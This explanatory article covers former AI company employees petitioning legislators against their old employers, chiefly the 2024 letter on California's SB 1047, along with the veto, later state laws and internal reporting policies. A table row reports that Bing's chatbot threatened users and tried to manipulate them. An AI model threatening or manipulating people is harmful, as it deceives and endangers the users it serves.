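# Former AI company employees who write to legislators against their old employer's position

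## What these letters are and the terms needed to read them

Since 2024, former employees of leading AI companies have written to governors, legislators and attorneys general to dispute their old employer's position on how the law should treat AI. In August 2024, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked California's governor and legislative leaders to back SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. In 2025, at least nine former OpenAI employees, named by Fortune, joined an open letter asking state attorneys general to stop the company from leaving the control of its nonprofit parent. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, had written a similar letter in September 2018, a few weeks after resigning from Google, telling a US Senate committee about a censored search engine that Google was developing for China.

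In the simplest case, a former employee writes to a public official to dispute the old employer's position on a bill, a regulation or a decision that the official has yet to make. The employers are mostly frontier AI companies (firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Current employees also petition governments. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if needed. Unlike former employees, these signatories could lose their jobs for signing, but a company may have other ways to put pressure on a former employee, such as a contract that forbids criticism.

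### Whistleblowing, policy dissent and resignation statements

People use "whistleblower" loosely for almost anyone who criticises a company from experience. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) applied it to themselves in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. Scholars use the term more narrowly.

The standard definition of whistleblowing comes from a 1985 paper by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. *Organizational Dissidence* defines it as a disclosure by "organization members (former or current)" of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that their employer controls, made to someone who "may be able to effect action". The practice does not have to be illegal. The person reporting it must lack the authority to stop it, and so must turn to someone with more power. Near and Miceli divided the process into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity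 is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it.

"Illegitimate" is the difficult word in the definition. Near and Miceli took it from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation acts legitimately when its members and society accept its authority to do what it does. A member who reports an act outside that authority is blowing the whistle, while one who dislikes something the organisation is entitled to do, and suggests improvements, is practising, in their words, "some other form of dissidence".

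Companies are generally entitled to lobby, so a letter that objects only to an employer's stand on a bill is not whistleblowing under this definition. It is better described as "policy dissent", meaning public disagreement with an employer's position on a law, with or without inside information. The classification can vary, because Near and Miceli also held that illegitimacy depends on who is judging. A former employee who thinks the company asked Congress for regulation and then fought it when it came may consider the lobbying dishonest, and therefore immoral under the definition.

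A resignation statement explains why someone is leaving. It need not reveal a fact, mention a law or address an official. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his departure from Anthropic on X in September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

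The differences affect whether the law protects the writer. Whistleblower statutes cover protected disclosures, which are reports that qualify because of their content, their recipient and the status of the person making them. SB 1047, for instance, would have protected people who warned the California Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Saunders and Kokotajlo sent their letter to the governor and two legislative leaders, and most of it was argument about the bill, with a few claims from inside the company. Their statement that fears of AI developers leaving California were "contrived" is an opinion about economics and politics, so it would not have counted as a report of danger under such a clause, whoever received it.

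Credibility also works differently for each act. Poulson told senators that a Google prototype would let a Chinese partner company look up a person's searches by phone number. A senator can ask Google about that claim, and engineers can confirm or refute it. Readers can judge the claim about developers leaving California from public evidence, and a former OpenAI researcher has no special authority on it. Because Coxon gave up a job, his statement is evidence of his sincerity. It is also evidence of how the risk looks to someone who has trained such models. The charge of gambling with lives does not, by itself, identify an event that an official could investigate.

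A dispute from October 2026 concerns whether three researchers fired by OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, were whistleblowers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the firings. The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", punished for sharing information with an outside AI safety group. According to OpenAI, the three had mishandled sensitive information, and the concerns they raised about safety played no part in its decision. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. If they did disclose a danger, the legal question is whether any statute covered that disclosure and that recipient. If they disclosed nothing confidential,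 "whistleblower" describes them less well, and the complaint against OpenAI becomes that it fired them for something they had not done.

*Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) draws the boundary elsewhere. It defines whistleblowing as one person, acting alone, disclosing significant wrongdoing to someone who can investigate and correct it, and suffering for doing so. Protest adds the mobilisation of a group, so on this view an open letter with many signatures is closer to protest. The requirement of suffering is odd because it makes the label depend on how the employer reacts, and a critic whose company left them alone would not count as a whistleblower. De Maria's more useful point is that people move between the two. "Monday's whistleblower may be Tuesday's petitioner", he wrote, while conceding that the evidence for this is more anecdote than research. Kokotajlo,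 who wrote with one colleague in 2024 and signed a group letter in 2025, offers further anecdotal support.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two responses open to anyone dissatisfied with an organisation. Exit means leaving, and voice means saying what should change and trying to persuade the members or leaders. Exit ends a person's part in what the organisation does. It can also work as a signal, since leaders who see people leave may change course.

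Hirschman originally assumed that exit generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty held people back, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He later qualified this comparison. The protests of 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State, reminded him that it changes in certain situations, because people can value speaking out for its own sake.

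Exit and voice are largely alternatives inside an organisation, because someone who has resigned can no longer raise a point in a meeting or take it to a manager. Near and Miceli cited Kolarska and Aldrich's distinction between "direct voice", an appeal within the organisation, and "indirect voice", an appeal to people outside it. Someone who has resigned can still use indirect voice, and Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing accordingly covers former members as well as current ones.

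Former employees no longer have a job at the company to lose, but their knowledge of it starts to go out of date on their last day, and leaving an AI company has sometimes put their equity at risk. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had demanded a promise never to criticise the company, on pain of losing vested equity (shares or share-like units already earned) worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the term in May 2024, after it became public.

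Near and Miceli reported a US government survey, published in 1981, that offers some evidence on why a person might write such a letter. The survey went to 12,000 randomly selected federal employees, and about 65% replied. About 80% of respondents put the likelihood that reporting would achieve something among their two most important considerations, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. What civil servants said would motivate them may not motivate engineers at an AI company, but the result suggests why a former employee might choose a legislator. A legislator can rarely order a company to stop doing something, but can vote on the rule in dispute, often within weeks.

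### Jack Poulson's letter to the Senate

Poulson's letter came six years before the current wave and has most of the same features. Poulson had joined Google in 2016 and worked on the accuracy of its search engine across languages. On 1 August 2018 he learned from press reports, as most of his colleagues did, of Project Dragonfly, a version of Google Search built to meet the Chinese government's censorship and surveillance demands. He first objected inside the company, calling the plan "a forfeiture of our values" in a message to his bosses quoted in The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018). He then resigned on 31 August, using what Hirschman calls exit to strengthen his voice. He told The Intercept (2018) in an interview that resigning before the decision gave "some chance of impact", and that he would have had no chance of changing it afterwards.

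The letter to the senators came afterwards and did a different job from the message to his bosses. Its full text is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Safeguards for Consumer Data Privacy* (2025), the printed record of a hearing held on 26 September 2018. Writing two days before that hearing, Poulson said he could "directly verify" four things:

- a prototype interface through which a Chinese joint venture could search a user's queries by phone number;
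- a censorship blacklist that included the English term "human rights" and the Mandarin for "student protest";
- code ensuring that searches for air quality returned only data approved by the Chinese government;
- a "catastrophic failure" of Google's internal privacy review, which one of the reviewers had described as actively subverted.

He wrote that other employees had escalated each of these points internally "to no avail". He contrasted the project with Google's AI Principles, in which the company had pledged not to design or deploy technology that violated widely accepted principles of human rights. He asked the committee to help protect future whistleblowers and to make Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, respond to the concerns of 14 human rights organisations.

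This was whistleblowing by Near and Miceli's definition, because Poulson, a former employee, disclosed practices he thought illegitimate to people with power to act. It was only loosely policy dissent. He called for greater oversight of the industry, but no bill was under consideration, so he was not opposing a Google position on one. His evidence was limited because he had not worked on Dragonfly and relied on a reviewer's description of the privacy review, although The Intercept's own sources gave a similar account. They said that privacy staff had approved parts of the code after hearing that it involved no user data, and later concluded that colleagues had misled them.

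The press had already reported much of what Poulson listed. He added a named insider's confirmation, on the Senate's record, when Google had confirmed almost nothing. Google did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment on the letter. Citi Newsroom reported that, when Senator Ted Cruz questioned him at the hearing, Enright confirmed that Project Dragonfly existed and said that a product was not close to launch.

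### The bills

The letters written since 2024 address specific bills, the first of which was SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it in a letter citing members of Congress who warned that it could stifle innovation, and Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to rebut that position. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but acknowledged in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that it had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

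Three states then passed their own laws. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), who sponsored the laws, described them as the strongest state laws of their kind.

A federal law on the same subject could override all of these state laws, which is called preemption. In September 2026, as the Senate worked on a federal framework for AI, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged senators to set a strong minimum standard and let states go further. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

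| Bill | What it requires or would do | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train publish a safety protocol and keep a way to shut the model down | Vetoed by Newsom, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, their policy for testing and handling model risks, and protect whistleblowers | Enacted 2025 |
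| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state | Enacted 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Gives developers a liability shield, meaning protection from lawsuits if they meet stated conditions | Proposed; the frontier safety law Illinois passed that year was SB 315 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Developers submit to third-party safety auditors, the first such requirement in a US law | Enacted 2026 |
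| Federal preemption proposals (2025–26) | Congress overrides state AI laws, with or without a federal standard in their place | Senate struck out a moratorium on state laws in July 2025; a new framework was in drafting in September 2026 |

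## The 2024 letter against OpenAI's position on California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), while Google, Meta and more than 130 startup founders wrote letters against it. OpenAI joined the opponents on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. Saunders and Kokotajlo responded with their letter the next day.

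### What the bill would have required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have placed its main duties on anyone who developed a "covered model". Until 2027 this would have meant a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. A firm that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model would also have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing-power thresholds, but the cost thresholds would have risen only with inflation, so small developers would have stayed outside the law.

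The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

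Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before starting to train a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to follow the protocol as written and publish a redacted copy.

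Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records that let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The bill prohibited releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the state's Attorney General.

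The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and a later one up to 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brice (2024) gave the fines as $50,000 and $100,000 in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, but in the final text those sums apply to operators of large computing clusters, who had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

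SB 1047's whistleblower section barred developers from preventing employees, by contract or otherwise, from giving information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It also barred retaliation. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A report of such a risk could concern an AI model of any size, even if the company had broken no law. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who used it a monthly update on the investigation.

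### The amendments of June and August

Some of these provisions were only weeks old when the two letters appeared. The Assembly's privacy committee had recommended stronger whistleblower protection in June, shortly after current and former staff of OpenAI and Google publicly asked for it. The staff had argued that existing law protected reports of illegal acts, but that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who led the committee, told The Markup that insiders had said they felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements.

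Wiener announced a larger set of changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in an overview. As Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described them, the main ones were these:

- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where the earlier text had demanded "reasonable assurance". Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases and means the care that a reasonable person would have taken.
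- The state could fine a developer only after actual harm or an imminent threat.
- A false statement of compliance would no longer be perjury.
- Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its most important tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member board.
- Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions. The earlier text had required them only to send these to the new regulator.

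Wiener said the changes took account of concerns Anthropic had raised. Most of them loosened the bill, but the duty to publish tightened it. Audits would also start earlier than 2028, the date proposed in a California State Assembly committee analysis. The changes did not win over opponents. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

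### OpenAI's letter to Wiener

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the company's letter. He thanked Wiener's staff for months of discussion and supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but gave several reasons for opposing the bill.

Kwon's main objection was that weapons risks are a matter of national security. OpenAI wanted federal bodies, including the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the US AI Safety Institute, to handle these risks because they had the necessary expertise. Kwon argued that oversight would become weaker and more fragmented if states competed with federal bodies for the few qualified people.

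Kwon also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, while a single federal framework would help the country shape global standards. He added that decisions about open-source models involve export controls and investment rules, which are federal responsibilities.

Kwon predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

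Finally, Kwon wrote that federal action was already under way. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the voluntary commitments OpenAI and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He argued that states should deal with narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centres and power plants.

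OpenAI objected to a state, rather than the federal government, regulating frontier models. Kwon did not criticise the bill's safety protocol, shutdown requirement, audits, fines or whistleblower section, and he asked for no amendment. Wiener could not have resolved the objection by redrafting the bill, because it applied to any binding state law on frontier models.

### The reply and its addressees

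Press accounts disagree about who received the reply. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that it went to Wiener. Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill* named only Governor Newsom, and Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024) named Newsom "and other lawmakers". Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed Newsom, Senate president pro tempore Mike McGuire and Assembly speaker Robert Rivas, but not Wiener. The original is dated 22 August, and the copy on the bill campaign's website is dated 23 August, with the same three addressees. The confusion may come from OpenAI's letter, which Kwon addressed to Wiener, with copies to Newsom, McGuire and the members of the Assembly.

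The choice of recipients made sense. Wiener had written the bill and needed no persuading, but McGuire and Rivas led the two chambers that still had to vote on it, and Newsom could veto it.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter. OpenAI added no new argument, so the case for its side has to come mostly from that letter and the text of the bill.

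### Whether Altman had called for regulation

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Altman, their former chief executive, had "repeatedly called for AI regulation" but opposed it now that "actual regulation is on the table". As evidence of his earlier support, they cited his May 2023 testimony to Congress, which called for government intervention, and a remark that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", for which they linked to the complaint in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

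The testimony shows that Altman wanted some kind of rules, but he was speaking to Congress, and Kwon could say without contradiction that OpenAI had asked for federal regulation in 2023 and still wanted it in 2024. The other remark is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's opposition, because "all regulation" would include a state's. But it became public through an opponent's legal filing, and few readers would take it as a promise to support every bill, state or federal.

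Kokotajlo gave better evidence to a reporter, Goldman, a few days later. He called OpenAI's opposition "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, he said, companies would study the long-term dangers of AI and make voluntary commitments about how to respond when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Those commitments would then serve as "a template for legislation and regulation". His account bears directly on the dispute over SB 1047 because it presents voluntary commitments as the first step towards law. Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI at the time, but this is only his recollection, and he did not say that the plan favoured state law over federal law.

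### Whether the bill required what OpenAI had already promised

The former employees wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. They said the main difference was that SB 1047 would make companies show the public that they were keeping their commitments and hold them accountable if they did not.

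Kwon's letter partly supports this. He cited the White House commitments as proof that OpenAI took safety seriously and wrote that they had "reinforced our existing practices". Brice likewise said the bill added legal obligations and enforcement to what Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised voluntarily.

Saunders and Kokotajlo did not, however, compare the bill's clauses with the promises, and their summary of the bill was selective. They mentioned the published protocol, whistleblower protections and the penalties for misleading the public, but left out the annual audit, the ability to shut a model down, the 72-hour deadline and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A governor who read only their letter would have had little reason to doubt their description of the requirements as "extremely light-touch". The full text supports the more modest claim that the bill had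 a similar purpose to the promises but added many mechanisms to enforce them.

OpenAI's defenders can also say that a promise differs from a statute, even if the wording is the same. A company may sincerely intend to test its models well and still not want a court to decide, after a disaster, whether its testing amounted to reasonable care. But the two authors wrote that if OpenAI would not accept a legal duty to do what it had promised, its opposition raised "questions about the strength of those commitments". Wiener made a related argument at legislative hearings that applied even if the companies were sincere. He said nobody could know who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face.

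### Whether the preference for federal rules was sincere

The harshest charge in Saunders and Kokotajlo's reply was that OpenAI's complaints "are not constructive and don't seem in good faith". They had no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives. Kokotajlo had left the company in April, four months before Kwon wrote, and neither he nor Saunders cited an internal conversation or document about its lobbying on the bill. They inferred bad faith from the weakness of OpenAI's arguments, so the charge depends on how weak those arguments were.

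The former employees' criticism of the federal bills was well founded. Kwon had presented the bills as part of a series "to regulate frontier AI models". By his own description, however, one gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another widened access to computing for research, and the third supported AI education. As the former employees pointed out, nothing he described would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. They added that "OpenAI knows as much", which is a guess, though a reasonable one about a company with its own policy staff.

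They also argued that Congress was unwilling to act and that if it ever did, it could override California's law. The bill included a clause stating that it would not apply where federal law preempted it, so SB 1047 could have served as a stopgap. Congress was still drafting a federal framework in September 2026, which supports their doubts.

The former employees had less to say on other points. They never answered Kwon's argument that federal agencies hold the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. The California Legislature had partly addressed it by telling developers to consider guidance from the AI Safety Institute and by reserving a seat on the oversight board for a weapons expert. OpenAI's view was also not limited to companies with money at stake. Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had written to Wiener on 7 August, two weeks before Kwon did, and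 she was one of eight California members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto the bill. In a later letter to Newsom, OpenAI was still asking California to align with federal standards. This consistency makes it less likely that the company invented the argument for the occasion, but a company that wanted no binding rules at all could have held the same position for just as long.

The warning about companies leaving California was weaker. Saunders and Kokotajlo called it "contrived" because OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left, and because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Wiener called the warning a "tired argument", as Brice reported, and made the same point about companies based elsewhere. He had also reminded startup founders that the exodus predicted over California's 2018 privacy law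 never came. If the law would still apply to a company that moved to Texas, it gives the company no reason to move. A company could still avoid the law by withholding its models from Californians, as Lofgren had also warned. The European case is some evidence that companies would not do this either, since OpenAI stayed after Altman threatened to stop operating in the EU.

The letter's last argument compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill was probably beneficial on balance. OpenAI, according to the letter, had "instead chosen to fearmonger and offer excuses". The contrast shows that a frontier AI company could work with the bill, but it does not prove that OpenAI was insincere, because a company that objects in principle to state regulation of frontier models has no amendment to request.

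### What the authors' experience added

Saunders and Kokotajlo listed incidents, with links to public sources, to show why lawmakers should not rely on OpenAI's promises.

| Claim in the letter | Where it was already public | The authors' own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made departing staff give up the right to criticise it or lose vested equity | Vox | Direct: OpenAI put these terms to both of them |
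| GPT-4 went into use in India too early, in breach of OpenAI's safety procedures | The New York Times, June 2024 | Kokotajlo says he witnessed the breach |
| Bing's chatbot, which used OpenAI technology, threatened users and tried to manipulate them | Time; The New York Times, February 2023 | None stated |
| OpenAI had a major security breach and fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns | The New York Times, July 2024; Business Insider, June 2024 | None stated |
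| Prominent safety researchers left, and one wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Posts on X by Jan Leike, a former head of OpenAI's superalignment team | None stated |

The Indian episode is the most relevant to SB 1047 because it concerns a company's failure to follow its own safety procedure. Kokotajlo told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft gave an early version of an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He concluded that when money and reputation are at stake, companies should not "be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". He and Saunders did not mention Microsoft in the letter, which makes the lapse look more like OpenAI's alone. When The Markup asked about Kokotajlo's comments, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that company policy protects employees' right to raise issues, without confirming or disputing the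 event.

Kokotajlo believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly. He said this before the amendments of 15 August, and the final text only partly supports his claim. If the model had been large enough to be a covered model, releasing it against the protocol would have been a violation, and the employer could not lawfully have punished an employee for telling the Attorney General. But Kokotajlo described no injury, damage or imminent threat, and without one of these the state could not have imposed the large fine.

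The other incidents are less useful for judging OpenAI's promises. Bing's behaviour was a product failure that anyone could observe. The equity terms, which OpenAI had dropped by then, show that it was willing to silence critics, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers by law, but they are weaker evidence of how carefully it tested its models. Resignations can be interpreted in several ways. Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, more general AI, about 16 remained, though he could not speak for everyone who had left. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It had set up a safety and security committee in May and added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August.

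Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none of the incidents had caused catastrophic harm, but wrote that this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. That is a forecast about future models, and past lapses can make it more plausible but cannot confirm it. Several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought at the time that such fears were overblown.

The letter disclosed almost nothing new. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan had already put some of the same complaints to Altman, writing that OpenAI appeared to be "prioritizing commercial success over transparency and safety" and citing the open letter that employees had published in June. Some journalists had found even those earlier allegations thin. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would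 probably be disappointed. The August letter added its signers' judgment, as people who had worked on safety and policy at OpenAI, that the company's case against SB 1047 was not honest. Lawmakers could check most of the supporting facts themselves, which made the letter easier to trust but also less dependent on who had signed it.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August and the Senate gave final approval the next day. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the votes as 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. In September more than a hundred AI company staff also urged Newsom to sign. He vetoed the bill on 29 September.

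Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would hold large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not they handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he worried that the bill could hold back innovation.

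The bill partly addressed the worry about adaptability, because a state agency would have revised the computing power thresholds every year. It did not address the worry about small models, which the $100 million threshold would have excluded. Newsom was also right about use. The duties depended on a model's size and the harm it might cause, so a developer could not avoid them by limiting the model to harmless work. Supporters of the bill would answer that a general-purpose model rarely stays limited to such work.

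Newsom sided with neither letter on their central dispute. He rejected OpenAI's main argument outright, writing "I disagree" to those who said that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He added that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols with enforceable consequences. Yet he reached the result OpenAI had asked for. He did not mention whistleblowers, the value of voluntary commitments or anyone's good faith, the subjects on which Saunders and Kokotajlo had most to offer. He had also been cautious before either letter was written, warning at a symposium in May that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it regulated too much.

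Senator Scott Wiener found Governor Newsom's reasons for the veto contradictory. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the text. He repeated the argument he shared with the two former employees, that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

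Newsom then convened a group of AI experts to recommend a different approach. Senator Scott Wiener put the group's recommendations into SB 53 the following year, according to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

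## How AI companies handle safety concerns internally

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to California's leaders after leaving OpenAI. Current employees can raise concerns through internal channels, such as a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board. Most people with something to report start there. Three-quarters of those who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to settle the matter inside their organisation. That 2021 figure appears in *AI Companies*, an appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.

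### From the first report to the outcome

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure of any frontier AI company, a thirteen-page *Raising Concerns Policy* dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026). Suppose an engineer there notices that nobody is properly monitoring a new model during tests.

The engineer must first decide whether the problem is misconduct or an "AI Safety Concern", because OpenAI handles the two differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's models, products or services could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include weak monitoring, gaps in testing before a launch, and failure to comply with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. But an intentional breach of an AI safety policy counts as misconduct, so the classification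 can depend on a colleague's intentions, which the engineer may not know.

The engineer then chooses where to raise the concern. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels", such as research meetings and launch reviews. At this stage the engineer's manager has most of the power. OpenAI expects managers to pass concerns on promptly, but a manager may also be responsible for releasing the model on time.

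If discussion fails, or the engineer is uncomfortable with it, the formal routes are the Compliance team and the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance manages. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024 and runs it around the clock. Employees can report anonymously and still exchange messages with Compliance, and OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify them. Anonymity protects employees less when only a few people know about the problem.

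Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject. In a misconduct case, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether someone broke a rule. For a safety concern, OpenAI says the process "is not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They do not have to decide whether the engineer is right about the danger.

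The review can end there if Compliance and the experts conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that involved the appropriate people. They can also escalate the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance controls access to the board on this route, and OpenAI describes no way for the engineer to appeal.

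When an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it sets no deadline and promises only to tell the employee when the review has ended. It warns that "not every concern may be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction".

OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. The ban covers subtle forms, such as isolating a colleague, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which leaves room for dispute over whether a bad review that follows a complaint is retaliation. The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and others who work for the company. It protects former employees only where European Union law requires it, so most people lose its protection when they resign.

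OpenAI tells staff that they may report to an outside authority, including Congress and the California Attorney General, without notifying the company, but it still treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the press, as misconduct. OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The three told NPR that this reason was a pretext (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

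AIWI reviewed OpenAI's earlier three-page policy on raising concerns and sent the company its criticisms. In a preliminary assessment of the new version, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that it at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when the criticisms arrived. AIWI welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the larger role for Compliance, since company lawyers have a duty to protect the company. But it found no guarantee that Compliance is independent of executives, no sign that the promise against retaliation is legally enforceable, and no commitment to report on how well the system works. AIWI added that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them into the policy.

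### What the other companies have published

In January 2026, AIWI still described OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company. Outsiders know much less about the arrangements at the other four.

| Company | Has it published its policy? | What outsiders can see | Figures on reports and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Procedure for misconduct and safety concerns, anonymous hotline, ban on retaliation, possible escalation to a board committee | None |
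| Anthropic | In part | Policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework and on retaliation; a summary of three reporting channels | None |
| Google DeepMind | No | The code of conduct of its parent, Alphabet, which covers its staff | None |
| Meta | No | A code of conduct that refers to the policy; a reporting line; the full harassment policy | None |
| xAI | No | Confirmation that a policy exists | None |

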